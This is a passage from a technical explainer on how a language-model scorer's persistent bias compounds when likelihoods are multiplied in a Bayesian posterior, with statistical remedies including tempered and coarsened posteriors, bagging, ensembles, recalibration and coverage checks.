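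The method outperformed an earlier approach that keeps a single hypothesis on all seven benchmarks. The digit-sum task shows the effect of the weights. The new method reached 100% accuracy in every run, while five independent runs of the earlier approach, combined with equal votes, averaged 67.2% because runs with wrong rules outvoted those with the right one. Choosing the best of the five in hindsight also gave 100%, so the right rule was often among the candidates, and counting mistakes was enough to identify it.

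A fixed error rate also limits the damage from a bad likelihood. If the real error rate is 20%, each mistake should count for 1.39 nats instead of 2.94. The posterior is then too confident, as if someone had raised the likelihood to the power 2.1. But the hypothesis with the fewest mistakes still has the highest likelihood, and hypotheses with the same number of mistakes still have equal likelihoods.

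The language model can still introduce a persistent error when it applies the rules. If it adds up digits incorrectly in a tenth of cases, those mistakes lower the right rule's likelihood, and a cruder rule that the model applies perfectly could end up with a higher posterior probability. As with the 0.72 coin, this is acceptable for prediction but not for finding out which rule is true.

The method also discards information. An explanation that makes cloudy water 60% likely and one that makes it 90% likely both predict "cloudy" for every sample, so they always make the same number of mistakes.

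*Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) uses a similar likelihood. GPT-4 helps propose the hypotheses, and the likelihood assumes a 1% chance that any example is mislabeled. After the search, the researchers adjust that rate to match human answers. Neither system tests whether a language model can estimate how probable an observation is, so their success is little evidence about ratings like Murphy's.

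### Several reports from one source

Suppose four newspapers report that the town's pipe has cracked, and all four rely on the same plumber. Multiplying four likelihoods counts the plumber four times. If each report's error has the same variance and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of k reports has a variance of [1 + (k − 1)ρ]/k times that of a single report. The k reports are therefore worth

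$$k_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, credit this result for normally distributed errors to Clemen and Winkler. With a correlation of 0.1, ten reports are worth 5.3 independent ones, a hundred are worth 9.2, and no number of reports is worth more than ten.

The formula also describes a scorer's persistent errors. With the correlation of about 1% from the earlier example, 100 observations count as about 50 independent ones.

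Asking more plumbers helps with double counting, because each adds an independent error, but it doesn't help with a scorer that misscores every plumber's report in the same way. When every report appears the same number of times, say three, the repetition raises the combined likelihood to the power of 3. When one source is repeated more than the others, the repetition can also change which explanation is most probable.

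By this formula, an exponent of 0.35 is the right correction for nine search results with a correlation of about 0.23. That correlation is plausible for web pages about a single event, so overlap could explain Murphy's best exponent, but not the lower ones.

Shao and colleagues tested whether language models make this correction themselves. In each of 2,976 small problems, two sources give three reports each about a hidden yes-or-no fact, and each report has a 65% chance of being right. The researchers varied how strongly reports from the same source depend on each other. The prompt gives the reliability, dependence and prior, so the exact posterior can be calculated from it.

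When a source's three reports agree, their exact value falls from that of three independent reports to that of one as the dependence among them grows. The last column shows the weight Claude Haiku 5.5 gave them, estimated from its answers.

| Correlation within a source | Exact value of three agreeing reports | Value by the formula | Weight given by Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.91 |
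| 0.3 | 1.70 | 1.88 | 2.64 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 1.36 | 2.18 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.91 |

The formula is slightly off in the middle rows because it assumes normally distributed errors, and these reports are yes-or-no answers. In the bottom row, the three reports are copies, but Haiku treated them almost as if they were independent. If both sources agree and the prior is even, the correct odds are 3.4 to 1, while Haiku's weights imply about 37 to 1.

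The stronger models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, came within 0.001 of the exact posterior in all but three of their 5,952 answers. GPT-6 Luna's answers stayed too close to the prior.

A common precaution is to tell the model to count each source only once. This helped Haiku when the reports were copies but hurt it when they were independent. The instruction made Opus and Sol worse whenever the reports weren't exact copies, because they followed it and discarded real evidence.

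The strong results depend partly on the prompt. In an exploratory follow-up, Shao and colleagues described the dependence in words but left out the exact figures. Opus then matched the full-information posterior in 319 of 998 problems and Sol in 435, compared with all 998 before. Some of that drop was unavoidable, because the models no longer had all the information needed to calculate the answer. But people who search the web have the same problem, since no article includes a figure for how much it shares with the others.

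### How stated beliefs move as evidence accumulates

Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, come closer than the experiments so far to following a belief as the evidence grows. They took biological hypotheses with known answers, such as whether a drug reduces the activity of a gene in one type of cancer cell. They showed language models between 0 and 16 results from related experiments and recorded the stated probability at every step.

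On average, every model moved toward the right answer as evidence accumulated, but the individual updates were too large. Igoe and colleagues measured this with a slope, which is 1 if an update of one nat matches a one-nat change in the actual log odds of the hypothesis being true. The untrained Qwen3 model, answering without written reasoning, had a slope of 0.13, so its updates were about eight times too large. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had higher slopes that were still below 1. A version of Qwen3 that the researchers had trained for calibration had the best slope, 0.89. In the terms used here, the slope is the exponent that would correct the updates on average.

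Accurate forecasts didn't guarantee well-sized updates. Another trained version of Qwen3 had the best overall forecasts but a slope of only 0.41.

Overly large updates do less harm in this setup than they would in a product of likelihoods. The model processes all the evidence again at each step and outputs a new total, so it can reverse an excessive update at the next step. If a system scored each result separately and added the scores, the excess would remain. To test whether adding would work, Igoe and colleagues took a supporting and a refuting result and compared the sum of their separate effects with their effect when shown together. For untrained Qwen3, the two differed by 1.7 nats on average, so adding even perfectly measured separate effects would not have reproduced the pair's effect on the model's total.

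The models also shared some errors. For the genetic-association hypotheses, every model gave too much weight to indirect evidence about the same genetic variant, compared with the experts' ranking. In the drug experiments, every model gave too little weight to drugs that work by the same mechanism. Averaging several models wouldn't remove shared errors, and a system scoring many results of the same kind would repeat them each time.

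Irrelevant text can also change a language model's confidence. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave older models science questions along with a passage that belonged to a different question. An irrelevant passage should leave confidence unchanged, but GPT-3.5's average confidence in its answer fell from 85% to 71%, and GPT-4o's from 93% to 86%. In log odds, those drops are about 0.8 and 0.7 nats. The comparison is rough because the passage sometimes changed the answer as well as the confidence. Still, if a scorer lowered an explanation's log odds by even a tenth of that for every irrelevant document, the total reduction over a hundred documents would be 7 or 8 nats.

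Other evidence suggests that language models discount repeated evidence when they read it all in one prompt. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 example answers that fit a certain personality and measured the probability that its next answer would fit too. Every example supported the same personality, so a Bayesian who treated the examples as independent would let the log odds grow in proportion to their number, N. The model's log odds grew more slowly and closely followed

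$$\log\text{odds}=c+\gamma N^{1-a}$$

where c reflects the starting belief, γ sets the speed of learning, and a is the discount. If a were 0.5, a hundred examples would have the effect of ten.

A discount like this would make a biased scorer less dangerous. In the coin example with the 0.72 error, the typical odds after 1,000 tosses are 500,000 to 1 in favor of the wrong explanation. If the log odds grew with the square root of the number of tosses instead, the odds would be only 1.5 to 1. But the discount would also slow correct learning, since an exact scorer would reach only 1.9 to 1 in favor of the right explanation.

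A language model's caution over a long prompt would probably also disappear in most learned posteriors. A system that scores each observation in a separate prompt gets an undiminished score every time and multiplies the scores outside the model. Evidence of that caution is therefore not evidence that a product of the model's scores will be cautious.

### What would isolate the scorer's bias

None of these experiments isolates the persistent error of a language-model scorer. Murphy's ratings come closest to the likelihoods of a learned posterior, but their errors are mixed with the effects of overlap between the search results. Shao and colleagues control the overlap, but they tell the model how reliable every report is, which leaves it little to misjudge, and they always use six reports. Zhang and colleagues count mistakes instead of asking for probabilities. Igoe and colleagues keep the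 model fixed while they vary the amount of evidence, as do Bigelow and colleagues, but both measure a belief that the model forms from everything in the prompt.

Sixteen results would also be too few to detect a small bias. In the earlier example, each observation had a fresh error of 0.10 nats and a bias of 0.01 nats. Over 16 observations, the bias would total 0.16 nats and the fresh error typically 0.40 nats. A researcher would need about 400 observations to detect the bias at two standard errors, and by then it would total 4 nats, enough to turn even odds into 55 to 1.

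A direct test would use observations with known probabilities. For example, a program could generate independent laboratory reports on the town's water, using the true chances of a cloudy sample under the cracked pipe and the old filter. The same language model would score each report separately under both explanations, and a researcher would compare the running total of the score differences with the exact log odds. The average discrepancy per report would be the differential bias. Repeating the test on many pairs of explanations, with the same facts worded differently, would show how much the bias varies and how often it exceeds the true gap.

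## Ways to limit the damage and what each one fixes

Statisticians have several ways to make a posterior less sensitive to errors in its likelihoods. Most of them reduce the posterior's confidence without changing which explanation it ranks as most probable. If that explanation is wrong, a developer usually has to correct the likelihoods using data whose true explanation is known.

### A fixed exponent below 1

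The simplest fix is to raise the likelihood to a fixed power below 1. In the coin example, the true heads probability is 0.60, but the scorer uses 0.72. An exponent of 0.1 reduces the typical log odds for the wrong explanation B after 1,000 tosses from 13 nats to 1.3, or odds of 3.7 to 1. The log odds still grow in proportion to the number of tosses, though ten times more slowly, so they reach 13 nats again after 10,000 tosses. An exponent that works for a small dataset is therefore too high for a large one. The exponents that Murphy found for at most nine search results would probably be too high for a thousand.

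A low exponent can change the ranking only by giving the prior more influence, so with even priors B leads as often as before. If A starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 in its favor, B needs about 530 tosses on average to catch up at full strength and about 5,300 with an exponent of 0.1. The delay helps if the prior favors the right explanation, but if it favors the wrong one, an exact scorer also needs ten times as many tosses to correct it.

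### Choosing the exponent from the data

SafeBayes, the remedy that Grünwald and van Ommen tested on their regression problem, sets the exponent by checking predictions. For each exponent between 0 and 1, the algorithm goes through the observations in order. At each step it computes the posterior from the earlier observations and records how badly the explanations in that posterior predict the next one. It keeps the exponent with the lowest total loss:

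$$\hat\beta=\arg\min_{0\le\beta\le 1}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\sum_h Q_\beta(h\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\,\big[-\log q(x_i\mid h)\big]$$

The loss is averaged over individual explanations, not computed from their averaged prediction. In the regression problem, the wiggly curves gave good log-probabilities only when averaged, so this loss penalizes them. In the simplest experiment, SafeBayes chose an exponent of about 0.4 and predicted very well. When the model was correct, it did hardly worse than ordinary Bayes. A lower exponent restores the right ranking in the regression problem because the flat line had substantial prior probability and the complex curves had overtaken it through the likelihood.

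SafeBayes wouldn't do the same for the coin. B predicts the tosses better than the scorer's version of A does, so the average total loss is lowest when the posterior moves to B as fast as possible, which happens at an exponent of 1. When two explanations tie, as 0.4 and 0.6 do for a fair coin, every exponent has the same average loss, so the criterion gives no basis for choosing one. Grünwald and van Ommen note that SafeBayes selects a very low exponent only if the ordinary posterior fails to concentrate, but a posterior with a constant bias concentrates too strongly.

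Wu and Martin compared SafeBayes with three other methods. Holmes and Walker's method matches the expected information gain to what it would be under a correct model. Lyddon and colleagues match the posterior's spread to that of a bootstrap, which redraws the data at random. Syring and Martin's generalized posterior calibration (GPC) also redraws the data and adjusts the exponent until 95% of the resulting 95% ranges contain the original estimate.

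Raising the likelihood to a power can fully correct a posterior if only its spread is wrong. For the instrument whose noise has a standard deviation of 2 when the scorer assumes 1, the right exponent is 1/4. In Wu and Martin's version of this problem, GPC and the method of Lyddon and colleagues kept coverage at 95% however large the error was. With SafeBayes and the method of Holmes and Walker, coverage fell below 95% as the error grew.

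Two harder tests separate errors in the posterior's spread from errors in its location. In the first, a regression, the noise depends on one of the inputs, but the posterior is still centered on roughly the right values. The second uses patients' reports of whether a treatment helped to estimate the smallest improvement in a diagnostic measure that patients notice. Here the model assumes a curve of the wrong shape, which shifts the estimate. The table gives the results for the most severe errors.

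| Method | Exponent, regression, 400 observations | Coverage, regression, 400 observations | Coverage, threshold, 100 patients | Coverage, threshold, 400 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPC | 0.53 | 95% | 74% | 24% |
| SafeBayes | 0.78 | 84% | 75% | 29% |
| Holmes and Walker | 0.89 | 81% | 73% | 23% |
| Lyddon and colleagues | 1.25 | 69% | 73% | 24% |

GPC corrects the coverage in the regression, but in the threshold problem every method's coverage gets worse with more data. Between 100 and 400 patients, the ranges from GPC shrink by about half, from 1.41 to 0.69, while the typical error in the estimate falls only from 0.59 to 0.50.

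Wu and Martin had success when they replaced the likelihood with a count of patients whose reports fall on the wrong side of the threshold. With GPC setting the exponent, coverage stayed at about 96% for every sample size, and the typical error fell from 0.74 with 100 patients to 0.43 with 400. The ranges for 400 patients were nearly three times as wide as before.

GPC and SafeBayes require a lot of computation because both calculate the posterior for many exponents and datasets. Wu and Martin also point out that GPC had good results but no formal proof.

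### An exponent that falls as data accumulate

A fixed exponent fails in large datasets because the total evidence can still grow without limit. Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, use an exponent that falls as observations come in. They treat the observations as a slightly corrupted version of ideal data that do follow the model. Their "coarsened" posterior assumes only that the two datasets are within some distance of each other, measured by KL divergence. Since nobody knows the distance, they give it an exponential distribution with an average of 1/α. The result is approximately Bayes' rule with the likelihood raised to the power

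$$\beta_n=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+n},\qquad\text{so that}\qquad n\,\beta_n=\frac{n\,\alpha}{n+\alpha}<\alpha$$

With few observations, the exponent is close to 1. With many, the whole dataset counts as at most α observations.

Miller and Dunson's first example is a fair coin whose records contain errors. The rival hypothesis puts a uniform prior on the probability of heads, and the two hypotheses are equally likely beforehand. They set α to 1,250 to tolerate errors that shift the share of heads by about two percentage points. If 51% of 100,000 recorded tosses are heads, the ordinary posterior gives the fair coin a probability of about one in two million. By their formula, the fair coin's coarsened posterior probability levels off at about 96% as tosses accumulate at that share. If the share is 56%, which is outside the tolerance, the coarsened probability falls to about 0.3%.

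The coarsened posterior ranks the models correctly here because the rival model spreads its predictions so widely that the fair coin starts with an advantage. The cap keeps the penalty for a small misfit from exceeding that advantage. The same thing happens when Miller and Dunson count clusters in data from two slightly skewed groups. The ordinary posterior adds more bell curves as data accumulate, while the coarsened one keeps favoring two.

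The coin with the 0.72 error has no such advantage. With α = 100, the exponent after 1,000 tosses is 1/11, which reduces the average log odds in favor of B from 13 nats to about 1.2. The average never exceeds 1.3 nats, however many tosses follow. B now gets more than 99% of the posterior in about 0.5% of datasets, down from 73%. The smaller exponent greatly reduces confidence in B but does not improve the ranking.

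The same cap also limits correct evidence. With an exact scorer and α = 100, the typical odds for A can't exceed 7.5 to 1, while ordinary Bayes reaches 560 million to 1 after 1,000 tosses. Miller and Dunson call this the main disadvantage of their method, since a model can turn out to be better than expected.

### Deriving the cap from uncertainty about the scorer

Miller and Dunson arrive at the exponent by doubting the data, but doubting the scorer leads to the same exponent. The derivation below uses a Gaussian approximation and is not a published finding.

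Let ȳ be the average score difference per observation, log q(x|A) minus log q(x|B). An exact scorer would give an average of D if A is true and about −D if B is true. The persistent error for this pair adds an unknown constant with mean zero and variance τ². Everything that changes from one observation to the next, including the evidence itself, has variance σ². So ȳ has a mean of D or −D and a variance of τ² + σ²/n. The evidence in ȳ is the log of the ratio between the two bell curves:

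$$\log\frac{P(\bar y\mid A)}{P(\bar y\mid B)}=\frac{2D\,\bar y}{\tau^2+\sigma^2/n}=\frac{n}{1+n\tau^2/\sigma^2}\;\bar y$$

The last step uses σ² = 2D, which holds when exact log-likelihood ratios are normally distributed. If there is no persistent error, the result is the ordinary sum, nȳ. A persistent error reduces the effective number of observations to n/(1 + nτ²/σ²), which never exceeds σ²/τ². The factor 1/(1 + nτ²/σ²) is Miller and Dunson's exponent with α = σ²/τ².

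For coins that land heads with probability 0.60 and 0.50, D is about 0.02 and σ² is about 0.04. If τ is also 0.02, the cap is 100 observations. The evidence then averages at most 2 nats, or odds of about 7 to 1, no matter how much data the engineer collects.

In general, the cap on the average evidence is 2(D/τ)² nats, so it depends only on how large the true gap is compared with the scorer's persistent error:

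| D divided by τ | Maximum average evidence (nats) | Odds | Chance that the wrong explanation wins in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.6 to 1 | 31% |
| 1 | 2 | 7 to 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 8 | 3,000 to 1 | 2.3% |
| 3 | 18 | 66 million to 1 | 0.13% |

The correction doesn't change the last column. When D equals τ, the wrong explanation still leads in 16% of pairs, but the leading explanation gets an average probability of 84%, which is how often it is right. Without the correction, that probability approaches 100% in almost every pair. Halving the scorer's persistent error makes the maximum evidence four times as large, so it helps much more than collecting data beyond the cap.

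The right cap differs between pairs of explanations. For coins of 0.60 and 0.59 and the same τ, it is about one observation. A developer who uses a single α for all explanations must therefore set it low enough for the closest pairs that matter, unless the scorer's errors on similar explanations also nearly cancel.

A cap is most useful in a large hypothesis space. In the earlier example, the right explanation had half the prior and a million rivals shared the other half, so each rival started 14 nats behind. The luckiest rival gained about 53 nats over 1,000 observations and overtook the right explanation. With α = 100 applied to the likelihood alone, that gain falls to about 5 nats, and the right explanation is again more probable than any single rival.

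### Averaging over resampled data

Miller and Dunson suggest combining posteriors from random subsets of about α observations, but they do not test this. Huggins and Miller (2020) study a similar method in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*. They draw M observations at random with replacement from a dataset of N and compute the posterior, then repeat this about a hundred times and average the posteriors. Researchers had proposed this idea for evolutionary trees in 2002 and 2003.

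Bagging reduces the false confidence that comes from near ties. When two wrong models fit equally well and M = N, the bagged posterior probability of each model is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whereas the ordinary one ends up near 0 or 1. If M grows more slowly than N but faster than its square root, the bagged probability settles at one half. Bagging also helps when one model is somewhat better. If the better model's average lead is two standard deviations, the ordinary posterior becomes certain of the worse model in about 1 dataset in 50, while the bagged posterior gives the worse model more than 90% in about 7 datasets in 100,000.

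Huggins and Miller's theorems cover models whose average lead grows no faster than the noise. A constant bias per observation produces a lead that grows faster, so the theorems don't apply to it. In large datasets, the bagged posterior for B is roughly the share of resampled datasets in which B leads. For the coin with the 0.72 error, that share is typically 81% after 1,000 tosses and 99.8% after 10,000. The next table compares bagging with the repairs above. A is the right explanation in every row.

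| Repair | Typical probability of B after 1,000 tosses | After 10,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9998% | practically 100% |
| Fixed exponent of 0.1 | 79% | 99.9998% |
| Bagging, M = N | 81% | 99.8% |
| Bagging, M = N^0.75 | 64% | 81% |
| Coarsened posterior, α = 100 | 77% | 79% |

Huggins and Miller recommend M = N^0.95 by default, which is about 700 when N is 1,000. They recommend M = N^0.75 when the models are probably quite wrong and data are plentiful. When one of the models is correct, bagging makes the posterior only slightly more cautious.

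The method requires computing about a hundred posteriors, though they can run in parallel. For a short list of explanations, a developer can store each observation's score once and resample the stored scores, which takes almost no compute. For a trained sampler, the method could require training a hundred samplers.

Comparing the two posteriors can also help detect a misspecified model. With M = N, the bagged posterior for a continuous quantity has twice the variance of the ordinary one if the model is correct, and five times the variance for the instrument with underestimated noise. Huggins and Miller's mismatch index for that instrument is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6, above their default cutoff of 0.3. But the index would be zero for an instrument with the right noise level that always reads two units too high, because resampling can't reveal an error that every observation shares.

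### Combining several scorers

Training several scoring networks and averaging their log scores addresses the persistent error more directly, because mistakes that differ between networks partly cancel. In simulation-based inference, Hermans and colleagues raised coverage by averaging networks, and Delaunoy reduced overconfidence using Bayesian neural networks with a new prior over their weights that works even with few training simulations. These results concern posteriors from a trained network, not scores multiplied over many observations.

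How much an ensemble helps in a product depends on how much of the error its members share. Split the persistent variance into a shared part and a part specific to each scorer. With K scorers, the cap becomes

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau_{\text{shared}}^2+\tau_{\text{own}}^2/K}$$

In the example with a cap of 100 observations, using five scorers with unrelated errors would raise the cap to 500. If the scorers share half of their error variance, five of them would raise it only to 167, and no number of scorers could raise it above 200.

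Scorers are likely to share errors when they learned from the same data or have the same design. Igoe and colleagues found shared errors even among language models from different companies. Disagreement among scorers reflects only the errors they don't share, so a developer who estimates τ from it will get too low a value and set the cap too high.

How the scorers are combined matters too. Suppose four of five scorers favor A and one favors B, each with near certainty after 1,000 observations. Averaging their final posteriors gives A about 80%, which reflects the disagreement. Averaging their log scores will usually produce a nearly certain posterior again. Weighting the scorers by the likelihood each has given the data so far creates another posterior built from a product, and it will tend to settle on a single scorer.

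### Recalibrating the log ratio for each pair

Recalibration can restore the right ranking because it corrects the scores before they are added. In Cranmer and colleagues' method, the developer measures how often each score occurs in data known to come from A and in data known to come from B, then replaces the score with the log of the ratio of those two frequencies. For the coin, each head should count 0.18 nats for A instead of 0.36, and each tail should count 0.22 nats against A instead of 0.58. The drift then returns to 0.020 nats per toss in favor of A.

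The new ratios also contain errors, because the frequencies come from a limited sample. With m tosses from each explanation, the recalibrated log ratio for the coin has a persistent error of about 0.2/√m nats. Putting this into the formula for the cap, with σ² = 0.04, gives a cap of about m tosses' worth of evidence. A developer who calibrates on a hundred tosses from each explanation therefore shouldn't trust odds that would take a thousand tosses to justify.

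Song and colleagues calibrate evidence about a language model's answers in this way. They fit the calibration on one set of questions and test it on others. They keep all the answers to a given question in the same set so that they don't fit the calibration to any of the test questions.

Their results also show that recalibration can correct how strongly a score counts as evidence but can't add information the score lacks. On problems from the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, their simplest version had its largest gain in the accuracy of its probabilities, but also its largest loss in the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Song and colleagues add that the meaning of such signals changes with the model, dataset, reasoning length and prompt, so a developer has to recalibrate when any of these changes.

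The main obstacle to recalibration is the number of explanation-observation pairs. A developer could recalibrate only the explanations with the highest posterior probability, but this would miss the correct explanation if the scorer's bias had already pushed its probability too low.

### Training a posterior on whole datasets

If a simulator is available, developers can train a network on complete simulated datasets of n observations instead of multiplying per-observation likelihoods, so the network's error enters only once.

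The input gets longer as n grows. Li and Tang (2026), in *Neural Estimation of Summary Statistics for Simulation-Based Inference with Non-asymptotic Guarantees*, deal with this problem by training two networks together. One compresses the dataset into a few numbers, and the other turns those numbers into a posterior. For coin flips, the number of heads is enough to summarize the data. In most problems, no short summary keeps all the relevant information, and on average the learned posterior can't be better than the exact posterior given the summary.

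For two classes of well-behaved problems with n independent observations, Li and Tang prove that the number of simulated datasets needed for an average error of 1/n grows only as a power of n. This is much slower than exponential growth, but it can still require a lot of simulation. If the power were 2, ten times as many observations would require a hundred times as many datasets, each ten times as long. They also describe two ways to improve the answer for a particular dataset. One uses the network's posterior as the starting point for a slower sampling method, and the other retrains the summary on simulated datasets that resemble the real one.

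A network trained on datasets of one size n can fail on datasets of another. Suppose a network trained only on sets of 100 tosses has learned to use the share of heads. At 60% heads, the correct log odds for A over the fair coin are 2 nats after 100 tosses and 20 after 1,000, but the network would return 2 in both cases. If it uses the number of heads instead, the 600 heads in 1,000 tosses are far outside its training range. Training on a range of sizes and giving the network n as an input should help within that range of sizes.

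A network's estimates of very high odds are also partly guesswork. A network trained on 100,000 simulated datasets has almost no examples from which to learn the difference between odds of a million to one and a billion to one.

This method restores the correct ranking only if the simulator is accurate. If a developer uses a language model to write the simulated observations, the model's errors affect the posterior again. For example, a network trained on tosses from A that land heads 72% of the time would learn the same posterior that the flawed scorer produces.

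### Testing at the number of observations that matters

All of these repairs need a check on data with known answers, and the check should use as many observations as the real application. The earlier example of readings with a standard deviation of 1 and a posterior whose peak is always off by 0.1 shows why:

| Observations | Shift, in posterior standard deviations | Share of 95% ranges that contain the true value |
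|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 94.9% |
| 10 | 0.3 | 93.8% |
| 100 | 1 | 83% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 11% |
| 10,000 | 10 | practically 0% |

A coverage test on single observations would need hundreds of thousands of simulations to detect this error, but ten simulated datasets are enough when each contains 1,000 observations.

Falkiewicz and colleagues check coverage at every confidence level at once. For each simulated dataset, they compute the share of posterior samples that have a lower density than the true parameter. If the coverage is right, these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across datasets. They add any departure from an even spread to the training loss to push the network toward correct coverage. A posterior that is just the prior would also pass this test, so they keep the usual loss, which rewards a high density at the true parameter.

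For a list of separate explanations, the test compares the probability given to each explanation with how often that explanation is correct. The coin scorer misjudges the probabilities for single tosses by only about six percentage points. Suppose a developer simulates datasets of 1,000 tosses, half from the 0.60 coin and half from the fair one. Of the datasets where the posterior gives the fair coin a probability above 99%, only 58% come from the fair coin.

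Plotting the log odds against the number of observations, n, shows what kind of error is responsible. On data from A, the average log odds of A over B should rise. A steady fall means the bias exceeds the true gap. Individual lines that wander around zero, with a spread that grows as the square root of n, point to a near tie. If the average rises and then levels off, a cap or discount is limiting the evidence. For the coin, 20 datasets of 1,000 tosses are enough to put the average slope four standard errors below zero.

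The developer should plot data from both explanations. On tosses from the fair coin, the same scorer picks the right explanation every time, but its confidence grows about five times too fast, which the developer can see only by comparing it with the exact log odds. When the exact odds are available, the average gap between the two lines, divided by n, estimates the persistent error for that pair. The spread of this error across many pairs estimates τ, which sets the cap. If the gaps tend to favor one kind of explanation, such as longer ones, the developer can subtract their average from the scores before applying the cap.

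The test data have to come from a source other than the scorer, such as old cases with known outcomes or a program with known probabilities. If the developer simulated the tosses for A using the scorer's own heads probability of 0.72, the log odds would rise by 0.10 nats per toss in favor of A, and the flawed scorer would pass all of these checks.
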